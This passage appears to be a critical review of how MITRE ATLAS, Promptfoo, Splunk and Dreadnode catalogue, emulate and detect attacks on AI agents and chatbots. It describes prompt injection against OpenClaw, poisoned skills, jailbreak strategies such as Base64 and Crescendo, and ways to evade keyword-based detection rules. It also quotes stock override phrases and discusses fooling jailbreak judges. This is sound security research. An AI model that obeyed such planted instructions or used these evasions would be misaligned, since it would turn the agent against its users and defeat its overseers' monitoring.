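| Open control panels | Panels on the public internet, missing or faulty logins, keys in plain text | The agent runs commands for whoever is typing |
| Poisoned skill | A site that hides some files and a download count that a script can inflate | The agent follows instructions in the skill's files |
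| One-click attack | A control page that sends its token to any address and a gateway that accepts connections from other websites | Nothing |
| HiddenLayer's web page | A misleading web address and a settings file that the agent's own commands can change | The agent mistakes text on a page for its owner's request, and later obeys the altered file |

The one-click attack can work without any text from the attacker reaching a language model. OpenClaw's developers could prevent it by having the control page check the gateway's address and the gateway check which website a connection comes from. Both checks are standard in web programming and work every time. HiddenLayer's attack has no equally reliable fix, but the developers could limit the damage by restricting what the agent may do after it reads an outside page.

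The open panels gave O'Reilly access both with and without the model's involvement. He could read the keys in the configuration file directly. When he typed commands, he didn't need to trick the model, because the agent could not distinguish him from its owner.

MITRE opens its report by claiming that systems like OpenClaw bring "entirely new exploit execution paths" that traditional security models don't cover. HiddenLayer's attack fits that description well, but the one-click attack hardly does. In the one-click attack, OpenClaw instead made the target more valuable, because a flaw in one control page gave the attacker a command line.

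### What MITRE did with the four exercises

MITRE's team gave each step an ATLAS label, as it had for the Copilot attacks, and drew the four attacks in one graph. It then used the graph to look for recurring techniques and count the ways to attack OpenClaw.

Such a graph is a form of attack flow, a diagram in which boxes represent an attacker's steps and arrows show how one leads to another. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense maintains a format called Attack Flow for these diagrams. The center intends the current version to help defenders turn evidence from an incident into connected steps and explain their decisions to both executives and technical staff. Oeltjenbruns, in *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*, put HiddenLayer's attack into this format in April 2026. The file gives its scope as "incident", but ATLAS classes the case as an exercise, a difference that matters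 when combining the file with other flows.

The February report names direct and indirect prompt injection, AI Agent Tool Invocation and changes to the agent's configuration as common techniques. MITRE argues that focusing on the most frequent ones lets defenders prioritise the likeliest vulnerabilities. Sundar (2026) goes further in the Center's announcement, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, saying that the team "deduced chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". A chokepoint is a step that an attacker cannot go around, and counting how often a technique appears does not show whether it is one.

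The report also lists 14 techniques alongside OpenClaw's weaknesses and possible defences. Six do not appear in the July 2026 versions of the four case records. Two of these are kinds of supply-chain compromise, but the poisoned-skill record lists a different kind. The other four include data destruction and exfiltration through an agent's tools, so the list is partly a forecast of what attackers might do. MITRE marked the defences for three techniques (malicious links, escape from the container, and changes to the agent's configuration) as still under investigation. All three were used in the one-click attack, which ordinary web security could have stopped earlier in the chain.

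### Were there seven new techniques?

MITRE says it discovered seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but doesn't mark them in its list. The July 2026 edition of ATLAS helps to identify some of them. Four techniques used in the OpenClaw records have a creation date of January 30, 2026:

- **Escape to Host** (AML.T0105) is breaking out of a container onto the computer that runs it.
- **Exploitation for Credential Access** (AML.T0106) is using a software flaw to steal credentials.
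- **Exploitation for Defense Evasion** (AML.T0107) is using a flaw to get past a security feature.
- **AI Agent** (AML.T0108) is using the victim's own agent as a channel for the attacker's orders.

Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists a fifth technique, Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool, among the February 2026 additions. MITRE has apparently since replaced it with AML.T0115.002, which covers the same behaviour. The remaining two may be sub-techniques, such as the one for malicious links. A total of seven is therefore plausible, but the evidence here identifies only five, and only one of those (Escape to Host) is in the report's own list.

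The five techniques were new to ATLAS but not necessarily to security, since three of them link to entries in ATT&CK. Exploitation for Credential Access and Exploitation for Defense Evasion link to the same entry (T1211), so a program that translated ATLAS labels into ATT&CK ones would merge two steps of the one-click attack.

MITRE's phrase "unique to OpenClaw" is harder to defend, because MITRE says in the next sentence of its report that all the techniques had been demonstrated or realized elsewhere. ATLAS also applies Escape to Host to research on other software for building language-model applications, which it dates to February 2025. The January 30 creation dates are two days before MITRE's date for the one-click exercise and four days before HiddenLayer's. MITRE may have known about the work in advance, or it may have planned some of the entries before the investigation.

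### Counting the shared steps by hand

Anyone can use the July data to repeat MITRE's search for shared techniques. The four records contain 49 steps: 10 for the open panels, 12 for the poisoned skill, 9 for the one-click attack and 18 for HiddenLayer's web page. MITRE changed some labels after February, so its own count may have differed slightly.

If sub-techniques count as part of their parent techniques, the records contain 33 different techniques, of which 11 appear in more than one attack. The table shows where each of the 11 occurs, with the steps of each attack numbered from 1.

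| What the attacker does | Technique | Open panels | Poisoned skill | One click | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the model instructions | AML.T0051 | 4 | 9 | – | 11, 15 |
| Uses the agent's tools | AML.T0053 | 7 | 11 | – | 13 |
| Changes the agent's configuration | AML.T0081 | – | – | 7 | 14 |
| Relies on an action by the user | AML.T0011 | – | 8 | 3 | – |
| Uses a misleading name | AML.T0074 | – | 10 | – | 9 |
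| Learns how the model's prompt is built | AML.T0069 | 5 | – | – | 3, 4 |
| Writes a malicious prompt | AML.T0065 | – | 3 | – | 5, 6 |
| Writes software for the attack | AML.T0017 | – | 1 | 1 | – |
| Acquires a domain | AML.T0008 | – | 2 | – | 7 |
| Puts malicious material online | AML.T0079 | – | – | 2 | 8 |
| Causes outside harm | AML.T0048 | 10 | 12 | – | – |

No technique appears in all four attacks. Prompt injection and tool invocation each appear in three, and the other nine techniques each appear in two. These counts support MITRE's emphasis on prompt injection and tool invocation, but changes to the agent's configuration are no more common than misleading names or the purchase of a domain.

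Several of the matches are little help in defending OpenClaw, because the victim can't control whether an attacker writes software, writes prompts, acquires a domain or puts material online. Both entries for outside harm describe things that O'Reilly could have done but didn't, so that technique is counted twice although nobody observed it.

Counting sub-techniques separately gives 39 labels, of which only seven recur. *Indirect* prompt injection still appears in three attacks, but one of those labels looks wrong because O'Reilly typed straight into the chat window of an open panel, which counts as direct injection elsewhere in ATLAS. MITRE uses *Direct* only for step 15 of HiddenLayer's attack, where the agent reads planted instructions from a file. If O'Reilly's step is relabeled *Direct*, *Indirect* appears in two attacks and tool invocation is the only label that appears in three.

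All four attacks run a command through an agent's access to the shell, but MITRE doesn't label this step consistently. It uses tool invocation (AML.T0053) in three cases and use of a command interpreter (AML.T0050) in the one-click attack, where a script sent the command to OpenClaw without going through the model. Readers who only count labels would therefore not see that every attacker used the same capability.

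### Why a common technique may not be a chokepoint

To find chokepoints, an analyst has to work out what the attacker could still do if a step failed. ATLAS's data doesn't show this directly, because MITRE links the steps of each exercise in a single sequence, as it did for the calendar attack. In the record of the open panels, for example, reading the configuration file leads to typing in the chat window, but O'Reilly could have done either without the other, and each gave him something valuable.

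Here, a defence counts as stopping an attack only if the attacker gets no stored keys and runs no commands. The next table applies that test to the attacks as the researchers carried them out.

| Step that the defender blocks | Attacks that include it | Attacks it would stop | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (AML.T0051) | 3 | 2 | Keys readable in open panels, and the one-click attack |
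| Tool invocation (AML.T0053) | 3 | 2 | The same |
| Configuration changes (AML.T0081) | 2 | 0 | HiddenLayer's script would already have run, and the one-click attacker would still have the token |
| Getting past the panel's login (AML.T0049) | 1 | 1, if every panel has a login | The other three attacks |
| Theft of the access token (AML.T0106) | 1 | 1 | The other three attacks |

Blocking configuration changes would still be useful. It would keep HiddenLayer's instructions out of the system prompt and prevent the one-click attacker from turning off the request for confirmation. But that attacker could still log in with the stolen token and probably read the keys in the configuration. Blocking this technique would therefore stop neither of the two attacks that use it, whereas repairing the token flaw would end the one attack that depends on it.

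The open panels and the one-click attack have no techniques in common, even when sub-techniques are counted as their parent techniques, so no single technique can be a chokepoint for all four attacks. A defender who blocked tool invocation and token theft would interrupt every chain at some point, but strangers could still read the keys in open panels. Stopping all four attacks takes at least three measures, and two of them (a working login and a fix for the token flaw) address techniques that would rank last by frequency.

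Removing the agent's shell access would prevent the commands in all four attacks, but it would not protect the keys in the panels, and it would take away much of what people install OpenClaw to do. A defender can instead run the agent on a separate machine and give it its own accounts, so that a successful attacker gets access to less.

Attackers can also replace a step that defenders block. Blocking prompt injection would have stopped O'Reilly's skill, but a skill can instead contain ordinary malicious code that doesn't depend on manipulating the model. ATLAS already has a real case, the email tool that secretly copied users' messages to an attacker. Attackers may therefore bypass a chokepoint found in four recorded attacks once defenders guard it.

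The frequencies also come from only four exercises, two of which O'Reilly carried out on consecutive days, and researchers tend to choose attacks that are new or instructive. According to Vectra AI's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw*, the most common way to compromise the agent is through a control panel exposed to the internet. If that is right, the most common route in practice appears only once in MITRE's graph, and an owner should check whether the panel is reachable from outside before working on prompt injection.

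MITRE described the February report as the first in a broader series on agents, and it has continued to add cases. By May, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) said its Secure AI project had helped add or update more than 20 case studies and had supported a "Knowledge Graph" for searching ATLAS interactively. More cases will make the counts less dependent on a few researchers. To find chokepoints, though, MITRE would need to record which steps an attack can succeed without. Testers could supply that information by blocking one step at a time and rerunning the attack.

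## Scripted attacks and the alerts built from them: MITRE, Promptfoo and Splunk

Testers need a script to rerun an attack many times or with one step blocked. A script also lets a company repeat a test after its supplier changes the model, and running it produces log entries that defenders can use to write alerts. MITRE has begun to write such scripts for chatbots. The testing tool Promptfoo includes ready-made attacks sorted by ATLAS tactic, and a researcher at the log-analysis company Splunk has used Promptfoo to develop detection rules with ATLAS labels.

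### MITRE's playbooks for attacking chatbots

MITRE's scripts come from Secure AI, a project of its Center for Threat-Informed Defense. The project also supplies ATLAS with techniques and case studies. In December 2024, the foundation through which MITRE then ran the Center listed tools and playbooks for emulating attacks on AI among the project's aims (MITRE Engenuity, 2024). *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* mentioned emulation again in May 2025, when the project entered its second phase (Sundar, 2025).

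A year later, Cunningham and Dotter reported that the project had produced guidance, best practices and a structure for the playbooks. The first scenarios are prompt injections against a company's chatbot. Testers can choose which model to attack because the supporting code uses Ansible, an open-source tool that sets up computers from a written list of steps.

Because testers can choose the model, a company about to replace its model can run the same attack on the old and new models with everything else unchanged. Testers can also substitute a model that follows injected instructions more readily, which gives them more successful runs in which to test an alert, without changing the logs or the alert itself.

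Comparing models this way is difficult because attackers fit their wording to the target. Zenity worked out its instructions for Copilot by trial and error, and HiddenLayer copied the markers that OpenClaw uses. If a script written for one model fails on another, the second model may be safer, or the script may need rewriting. Testers should therefore adapt the attack to each model before comparing success rates.

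Sixteen organisations supported this phase of the project, including AttackIQ, which sells breach-and-attack simulation, and CrowdStrike, which sells AI red teaming. Both could use free playbooks in their own products. Most of the other members, such as JPMorganChase, Lloyds and HCA Healthcare, are more likely to buy such tests than to sell them, and could compare a vendor's work with the public scripts.

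In May, MITRE planned to release the code through the ATLAS project's GitHub account and to add plug-ins for Caldera, its free emulation software. As of August 22, there was no clear sign of a release. The account's front page listed ten of its 16 public repositories, and none of the ten contained the playbooks. One contained an assistant that answers questions about ATLAS, a tool MITRE was still planning in May.

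### An earlier attempt: Arsenal

Caldera carries out attacks as a series of small scripted actions called abilities. An "adversary" is a set of abilities that together imitate an attacker. In early 2023, MITRE released two plug-ins, Arsenal and Almanac, to add ATLAS techniques and adversaries that target AI systems.

Arsenal predates most companies' chatbots. According to its description on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the June 2023 version could search a machine for graphics processors and for model files made with TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. It could then steal a model, or use Microsoft's Counterfit tool to attack one that classifies images. None of the abilities in the description involves sending a prompt to a language model.

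The index's copy of the repository data, from November 2024, shows no change to the code since August 2023. Arsenal would still suit a company that runs its own image classifiers and can accept the old versions of Linux the plug-in requires. Before Arsenal can test a chatbot, MITRE has to write new abilities for it. The plug-in also has to repeat each attempt and record the success rate, which isn't necessary when it searches for model files.

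### How Promptfoo turns a tactic into attacks

Promptfoo is an open-source program that tests applications built on language models. A user names an ATLAS tactic in a settings file, and Promptfoo replaces the name with a preset list of checks. Each check, or "plugin", produces requests of one kind, such as attempts to extract the system prompt.

The user can also add "strategies", which change how the requests are worded or delivered. One encodes them in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits that a simple filter may not recognise. Another, Crescendo, builds up to the forbidden request over several messages. Promptfoo sends the finished requests to the application and grades the replies.

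Promptfoo's guide to these presets, *MITRE ATLAS*, lists checks for 15 of the 16 tactics and marks AI Model Access as a gap. The table shows the six presets that the guide explains in detail.

| ATLAS tactic | The attacker's goal | What the preset tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning | Whether the application reveals its system prompt, internal policies, user roles or competitive information |
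| Resource Development | Acquire or build what the attack needs | Whether the model helps with cybercrime, illegal drugs or weapons |
| Initial Access | Get into the system | Indirect prompt injection, database and shell commands, exposed debugging functions, help with cybercrime, and other routes |
| AI Attack Staging | Prepare an attack on a particular model | Indirect prompt injection, instructions in invisible characters, excessive agency and made-up facts |
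| Exfiltration | Steal data | Indirect prompt injection, invisible characters, and leaks of personal data or the system prompt |
| Impact | Disrupt the system or cause harm | Harmful content, unauthorised actions, impersonation, and use of the application for other purposes |

Indirect prompt injection appears in three of the six presets (Initial Access, AI Attack Staging and Exfiltration), so an application that follows planted text could fail all three because of one weakness. A manager who saw three failures in the report might order three repairs, and one successful repair would appear as progress on three tactics.

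The presets also stop at the level of tactics. Promptfoo says its plugins map to six ATLAS techniques, including prompt injection and exfiltration through an agent's tools, but its guide doesn't match each plugin with a technique. A tester who needs an AML.T number for a finding has to choose it by hand or use software that labels results.

### Resource Development and questions about drugs

The preset for Resource Development is the furthest from MITRE's meaning. In ATLAS, the tactic covers acquiring accounts, tools or infrastructure, or preparing material for an attack. In EchoLeak, it covered writing the email and setting up a server to receive the stolen data. The preset instead checks whether the model refuses to help with cybercrime, drugs and indiscriminate weapons. The guide lists these checks directly below its own definition of the tactic, which is close to MITRE's.

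A reasonable argument supports part of this mapping. Criminals use language models to write malicious code and phishing messages, and a company's chatbot that agreed to help would be one of their resources. Attackers also do most of their preparation where the target can't observe it, so an automated test of a chatbot could hardly cover the tactic any other way. A loose mapping at least reminds the tester to check for this kind of misuse and puts the result in a category the security team already has.

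That argument works for the cybercrime check but not for the other two. Instructions for making a drug don't help anyone attack an AI system. If the chatbot provides them, the company has a harmful-content problem, which ATLAS already covers with its jailbreak technique, AML.T0054. Promptfoo's Impact preset also tests for harmful content, so the same bad answer can count as a failure under two tactics.

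A good result is more likely to mislead. A chatbot that refused every request about crime, drugs and weapons would pass the Resource Development preset, yet the attackers behind EchoLeak could have prepared their entire attack without asking it anything. A client might take the pass as evidence that the company can detect or disrupt an attacker's preparations, which Promptfoo never tested. Promptfoo could mark most of this tactic as a gap, as it does for AI Model Access, and report the refusals separately.

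### Who owns Promptfoo

On March 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had agreed to buy Promptfoo and would build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that run AI agents. The purchase had not closed at the time. According to the project's GitHub page, Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI and remains open source.

The tool therefore belongs to a company whose models it tests. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo promise to keep supporting a range of providers and models. They also expect access to OpenAI's research to improve the product, which is plausible. Anyone can inspect the open code for checks that favour OpenAI's models, but a buyer comparing suppliers would be wise to repeat a sample of the tests with another tool or grade some replies by hand.

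### Splunk's laboratory

Companies use Splunk to collect and search logs from their computers. A detection rule in Splunk is a saved query that runs at intervals and raises an alert when it finds a match. *Using Splunk to Develop Local LLM MCP Mitre Atlas Detections* (Soto, September 2025) describes an experiment in writing such rules for attacks on a language model.

The laboratory ran in containers on his own equipment. It had four main parts:

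- Llama 3.2, an open model, ran on Ollama, a program that lets people run language models on their own computers.
- A server using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, interacted with Ollama.
- Promptfoo attacked both of them.
- Splunk received their logs.

Soto says getting the logs into Splunk was half the challenge. Ollama logs plain text instead of named fields, and the logs usually leave out the prompts. He turned on the most detailed logging, installed a particular version of Ollama to capture the prompts, and wrote Python scripts to convert the text into a structured format. After several Promptfoo runs, he loaded the converted logs into Splunk and used them to write four rules, two for Ollama and two for the MCP server.

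A company with a standard Ollama installation would therefore have almost nothing to search. Its logs might show when someone sent a request and that they received an answer, but a prompt injection could leave the same entry as a question about holiday pay.

### One rule from attack to alert

The rule for prompt injection carries the label AML.T0051. Suppose Promptfoo sends the model a message that tells it to disregard its previous instructions and reveal its system prompt. If those words reach the log, the rule works like this:

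1. It takes the sender's network address from the log entry. If it finds none, it marks the entry as an internal process.
2. It compares the entry with lists of words and symbols. "Disregard" and "system" are on the list of injection keywords, and "previous instructions" is on a list of phrases that try to override instructions.
3. It counts the matching entries in each ten-minute period.
4. It selects the period if any list has at least one match, or if the model received more than 20 requests.
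5. It produces a row with the time and the counts for each network address in that period.

The analyst sees the address of the machine that ran Promptfoo and at least one match in two of the columns. The row doesn't include the message, so the analyst has to return to the logs to read it.

The last step can also flag innocent users. The rule counts matches for the whole server and gives the same totals to every address active in those ten minutes. If one employee attacks the model while nine others use it normally, all ten appear in the alert with identical counts. If none of the entries in the period has an address, the rule discards the result and the analyst sees no alert.

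The address helps even less with indirect injection, because the alert would show the employee's machine or the application's server. To find the attacker, the analyst needs to know which document or email the application retrieved.

### Normal use that triggers the rule

Every condition in the rule matches some ordinary activity.

| What the rule counts | Ordinary activity that also matches |
|---|---|
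| Words such as "ignore", "system" and "bypass" | A question about the payroll system |
| Phrases such as "act as" and "pretend to be" | A question about whether a parent company can act as guarantor |
| Phrases such as "new instructions" | A request to summarise new instructions from head office |
| Errors in decoding text | A file with an unusual character set |
| Brackets, rows of dashes and code marks | Almost any question that includes computer code |
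| More than 20 requests in ten minutes | Eleven people who ask two questions each |

A single match is enough for the rule to select a ten-minute period, so on a busy server it could select all 48 periods in an eight-hour working day. The program's own messages could also trigger the rule. Soto notes that the logs include details about memory and other hardware, and a routine message about "system memory" contains one of the keywords.

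A company could reduce false alarms by removing the conditions for brackets and request numbers and requiring matches from two lists. The alert would then be more useful against crude attempts, but also easier to avoid.

### Attacks that the rule would miss

An injection that reads like routine business, as EchoLeak's email did, could match none of the word lists. If it contained a link in square brackets, the rule would select it because of the brackets, along with a large share of the day's harmless traffic.

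Simpler changes would work too. The lists are in English, so an injection in French might not match. Base64 hides the words unless something decodes them first. The query is also case-sensitive, and all its keywords except "SYSTEM" are in lower case. "Disregard" at the start of a sentence therefore doesn't match "disregard", although other words in the message might match other keywords.

The rule may search the wrong text. It looks for the keywords in the "msg" field, but it converts the separate "prompt" field into a number and treats it as the prompt's length. If an installation doesn't record the words of the prompt in "msg", the keyword search examines only Ollama's own messages. Anyone who copies the rule should first send a harmless test phrase and check which field it appears in.

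A match also doesn't show whether the attack worked. If an injection succeeds once in ten attempts, the rule flags all ten alike. To find the one that succeeded, an analyst has to look at what the model did next, such as which tools it called and with what parameters.

### Rules that may detect the tester

Soto's other three rules look for signs of heavy load. One covers Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034), in which an attacker sends useless or computationally heavy requests to run up the victim's costs. It counts log entries that mention processors or memory and reports any group with more than five in an hour. This count doesn't measure how hard the machine is working, and loading a model can produce several such entries.

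The rule for cost harvesting through MCP flags any process with more than five timers of 30 seconds or more in five minutes. The denial-of-service rule (AML.T0029) triggers on more than 20 network events in a minute. These events include closed connections, which also occur when a request ends normally.

Promptfoo creates this kind of load because it sends many requests in quick succession. A rule written from its logs may therefore detect automated tests better than real attacks. Each of the Copilot attacks needed only one email, which adds hardly any load, so a rule based on the number of requests would not detect it.

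The ten-minute periods also make it easy to overestimate the prompt-injection rule. If Promptfoo sends 200 injections in ten minutes and the rule matches only one, the analyst still gets an alert, and the test appears to have succeeded. A tester could find out how many of the 200 the rule detects by sending one in each period, with no other traffic, but that would take about 33 hours. Running the query separately on each log entry would be quicker.

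Soto gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm count. His experiment shows that available tools can produce an ATLAS-labelled alert from a Promptfoo attack, which was its stated purpose. A company would also have to run the rule on a week or so of its own normal traffic before relying on the alert.

### Splunk's later rules and their ATT&CK labels

Splunk has since released an add-on that collects Ollama's logs, but the parsing problem persists. Splunk says values in these logs can be ambiguous because of their position. Splunk's *Suspicious Ollama Activities* lists eight rules for this data, all labeled with ATT&CK rather than ATLAS.

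Splunk's new rule for prompt injection, *Ollama Suspicious Prompt Injection Jailbreak*, counts answers that take more than 30 seconds, on the theory that complex malicious prompts take longer to process. Ollama's ordinary request log includes response times, so the rule can work without examining the prompts. Splunk acknowledges that long documents, difficult questions, batch jobs and slow hardware can cause false alarms.

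The rule reports a network address only after more than 170 slow answers in ten minutes. That is over 5,100 seconds of processing, or about nine slow requests running at once on average. One person typing injections into a chat window would never reach that number. An automated scan might, and so might an office whose staff share one address and a slow server.

The query contains other inconsistencies. It rates any result with more than 50 slow answers as critical, so the two lower ratings can never appear. According to its description, the rule monitors Ollama's "/api/chat" address, but the query searches for a different chat address. Splunk labels the rule experimental, and its automated tests are failing. The rule is also off by default, so a company could count it as coverage of prompt injection when it isn't running.

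The labels also make it harder to match findings to alerts. In 2025, the prompt-injection rule was labeled AML.T0051, but the later one is labeled T1059 (Command and Scripting Interpreter) and T1190 (Exploit Public-Facing Application). If a consultancy reports a successful injection as AML.T0051 and the client searches its Splunk alerts for that number, the later rule's alerts won't appear, even if it detected the attack. T1059 also fits poorly when the model can't run commands. ATT&CK's new Direct Prompt Injection entry, T1699, would be a closer match, although the rule can't distinguish direct from indirect injection by response time.

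Splunk users can still get ATLAS labels from other sources. *MITRE ATLAS AI Threat Detection for Splunk* (House, 2026) offers an independent app with ten rules, nine of them with ATLAS labels, and setup instructions for 12 model providers. Splunk also has a rule for prompt injection in MCP traffic. According to RuleHound's *MCP Prompt Injection*, the rule searches for stock phrases that tell a model to ignore earlier instructions, and legitimate security research can trigger it. Like Soto's word lists, it should catch attackers who copy a well-known phrase but miss those who write their own.

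### Better logs

A better query can't make up for missing evidence. Mishra's *Detecting unauthorized tool calls using Ollama and Splunk*, presented at the DEF CON 34 security conference, introduces PromptMon, a small Python library that developers add to applications that use Ollama. It records prompts in a consistent format and sends them to the security team's log system. Developers can connect their own classifier to score how suspicious each prompt is.

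This would remove much of the work that Soto did by hand, and the analyst could read the prompt behind an alert. The classifier could still make mistakes, as Microsoft's did with EchoLeak. The log would also contain whatever employees told the assistant, including confidential material, so the company would have to restrict access to the log and limit how long it is kept.

Logs of tool calls can help detect attacks whose wording looks harmless. If an employee asks for a summary and the assistant then emails an unfamiliar address, a rule can match that combination in any language. The log fields that Intrinsec recommends would supply the evidence for this rule. The rule would miss Zenity's payment fraud, however, because Copilot only searched the mailbox and answered the question. To catch that fraud, a rule would have to compare the false account number with the company's supplier records.

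## Dreadnode's automatic labelling of attacks on Llama Scout

Promptfoo leaves testers to choose technique labels for their findings. Dreadnode, an American security firm, sells software that chooses the labels automatically, along with the attacks and the severity ratings. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, May 2026), written by three Dreadnode employees, describes the system and a test in which it ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. The paper includes enough totals to check the main result.

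### From a sentence to a rated finding

An operator names a target and types a goal in ordinary language, such as getting the model to write ransomware. An agent then selects attacks, writes and runs a Python script that carries them out, and collects the results. If the operator asks for a different attack, the agent keeps the same target and goal.

The agent had a catalogue of more than 45 attack methods and 450 "transforms", which reword or encode a request before the target receives it. In the test, it used three methods, all of which have a language model act as the attacker and revise its requests in response to the target's answers.

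- **Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP)** tries several wordings, drops the unpromising ones and develops variants of the rest.
- **Graph of Attacks with Pruning (GAP)** works similarly, but can reuse what it learned on one branch in another.
- **Crescendo**, which Promptfoo also offers, builds up to the forbidden request over several messages.

A language model also acts as the judge and scores each reply from 0 to 1 according to how fully the target complied. The software then assigns a severity based on the score and the type of goal. A score of 0.9 or more is critical for harmful content but high for bias, and a score from 0.7 to 0.89 is one level lower in each case. Below 0.7, the type of goal makes no difference. Scores of at least 0.5 are medium, scores from 0.3 up to 0.5 are low, and anything less is "info".

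Dreadnode's severity rating, unlike the CVSS scores that Praetorian uses, depends on how fully the model complied and which of 15 categories the request belongs to. Requests for ransomware and for a misleading phone message to voters are both rated critical if the model complies fully.

### The test

The target was Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released in April 2025, so the results don't measure current models. The agent worked through 68 goals involving harmful content or bias. It combined the three attack methods with four transforms (a fake safety-researcher persona, role play, translation and Base64 encoding) and also tried requests without a transform.

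Running every combination would have taken 1,020 attacks. The agent ran 674, made up of 7,727 trials (single exchanges with the target), or about 11 per attack. Dheekonda and colleagues don't explain how the agent chose which combinations to skip, and skipping weak ones would raise the success rate.

The target was also a model with no documents to search and no tools to use, so the test could not include indirect injection or file theft, although Dreadnode's catalogue covers both. The test was much more like the red teaming AI developers do than like emulating an intruder.

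Dheekonda and colleagues say the three-hour run "directly validates" their claim that the system reduces weeks of work to hours. But they didn't time a human team on the same goals, and they acknowledge that a full engagement would take days. They also didn't compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. Their best evidence for automation is an earlier study by Mulla and others, including Pearce and Landers, of 214,271 attempts at 30 security challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%.

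### Where the 85% comes from

The paper's headline result is an attack success rate of about 85%, but its table of outcomes lists 401 jailbreaks, 20 partial successes and 253 refusals. That gives a success rate of 62.5% (421 of 674) if partial successes count in full, or 59.5% if only full jailbreaks count.

The severity totals suggest an explanation. The table lists 573 findings, which is 85% of 674. Excluding the 152 low-severity findings leaves 421, the same number as the jailbreaks and partial successes combined.

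| Judge's score | Severity | Attacks | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | Critical, high or medium | 421 | 401 jailbreaks and 20 partial successes |
| 0.3 to 0.49 | Low | 152 | Refusals |
| Below 0.3 | Info | 101 | Refusals |

The last two rows add up to 253, the number of refusals, so the 85% appears to include 152 attacks that the same table counts as refusals. This is an inference from the totals, since Dheekonda and colleagues don't explain the calculation. Some of those 152 replies may have contained a little useful information, but a client would hardly expect a success rate to include them.

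Dheekonda and colleagues also report success rates of 100% for Crescendo, 100% for GAP and 96% for TAP, which can't average as low as 85% however they are weighted. They may have counted a goal as achieved if any version of the attack worked, which would give higher figures than counting each attack separately. They also describe the 232 critical results as 34.4% of findings, but that is their share of all attacks, and they make up 40% of the 573 findings.

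Dreadnode's documentation defines the attack success rate differently, as the fraction of trials that achieved the goal. In Dreadnode's *Run your first AI red-teaming campaign*, the agent tries five versions of one goal and reports a rate of 80% because four of them worked. Those four took five trials in total, while the fifth version failed 70 times. By the documentation's definition, the success rate is at most 5 in 75, or about 7%.

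Counting versions shows whether a patient attacker can eventually get through, while counting trials shows how often a single request succeeds. Unless the report specifies which it counts, the reader can't tell whether 80% means that the model complies nearly every time or that it complies after enough attempts.

It's also unclear which model this example describes. Dreadnode's *Case Study*, an earlier version of the walk-through, reports the same scores and trial counts for Llama Scout, but its instructions and recorded assessment name Llama 3.3, an older Meta model. The later version names Llama 4 Scout throughout. Two separate runs would be very unlikely to produce identical results, so one of the pages probably names the wrong model.

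### One model as attacker and judge

Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote the attacks on Llama Scout and judged whether they had worked. Dreadnode's sample code also uses one model for both jobs.

Kimi K2 may make the same mistakes as attacker and as judge. If it misclassifies confident descriptions of malware as working malware, it may steer the target towards producing them and then score them highly. A different judge might give them lower scores. Dheekonda and colleagues don't compare Kimi K2's scores with those of another model or a person, so the size of the effect is unknown.

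In one example from their appendix, the operator wanted a program that loads malicious code past Windows's defences. The printed reply has a few lines of code that look up a standard Windows function, followed by a claim that the complete program exists. The judge gave it 1.0, the highest score. The printed version may be shortened, but Dheekonda and colleagues don't mention running this or any other code the model wrote. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) discusses earlier research on a similar failure, in which models write harmful-sounding but deceptive answers that fool safety classifiers.

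The walk-through has a simpler mismatch. The operator asked for a way to break the password on a login page, but the model wrote a keylogger, a program that records what someone types. Although a keylogger can steal passwords, it doesn't meet that request, yet the judge scored the replies between 0.8 and 0.9.

Repeated trials make a judge more likely to record a failed attack as a success, whichever model does the judging. Suppose the judge mistakes 2% of refusals for successes and the attack stops at the first recorded success. If the target refuses every time and the judge's mistakes are independent, an attack with 11 trials has a 20% chance of being recorded as a success. With 25 trials, roughly TAP's average in the test, the chance is 40%.

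Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured such errors in three general chat models used as judges. Precision, the share of replies marked as harmful that really were, ranged from 0.81 to 0.94. Recall, the share of harmful replies that the judge caught, ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The same set of replies could therefore produce very different success rates depending on the judge.

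These errors push the rate in opposite directions. If Kimi K2 had a precision of 0.81, only 341 of the 421 successes would be real, and the rate would fall to 51%. If it also had a recall of 0.65, those 341 would be about two-thirds of the real successes, and the true rate would be 78%. This calculation is only an illustration, because Gao's judges and test replies were different, but even the corrected 62.5% could be too high or too low.

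Gao also found that adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful reply made the chat-model judges reverse their verdict in 57% to 100% of cases. A single sentence of refusal at the start accounted for much of this. Llama Scout's replies often open with a disclaimer, so a judge with this weakness would miss some successful attacks. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's resistance to manipulation depended heavily on both its instructions and the model used. Dheekonda and colleagues name their judge model but don't print its instructions.

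Dreadnode could reduce much of this uncertainty with little extra work. Its software stores every prompt and reply, so a second model could score the same replies without repeating any attacks. A person could then read the replies that the two models scored differently, although matching scores could still be wrong.

### Two ATLAS labels for every kind of harm

Dreadnode also attaches labels from ATLAS, OWASP, a NIST framework and a Google framework. According to Dreadnode's *Compliance*, each attack method has a preset list of labels that the software applies to every finding the attack produces. The labels also depend on the type of goal and the characteristics of the finding.

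For the Llama Scout test, Dheekonda and colleagues list only two ATLAS labels, AML.T0051.000 (direct prompt injection) and AML.T0054 (LLM Jailbreak). These labels therefore don't distinguish between ransomware code, instructions for self-harm and a job advert in gendered language. The labels from the other frameworks don't either, since the paper lists only one each for NIST, Google and OWASP. The walk-through with a single goal produced the same five labels as the test with 68 goals.

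Both ATLAS labels are defensible for the ransomware, because MITRE counts this kind of misuse as direct injection and the model's safety training should have prevented the answer. But AML.T0054 is attached to every finding, so it can't help anyone sort them.

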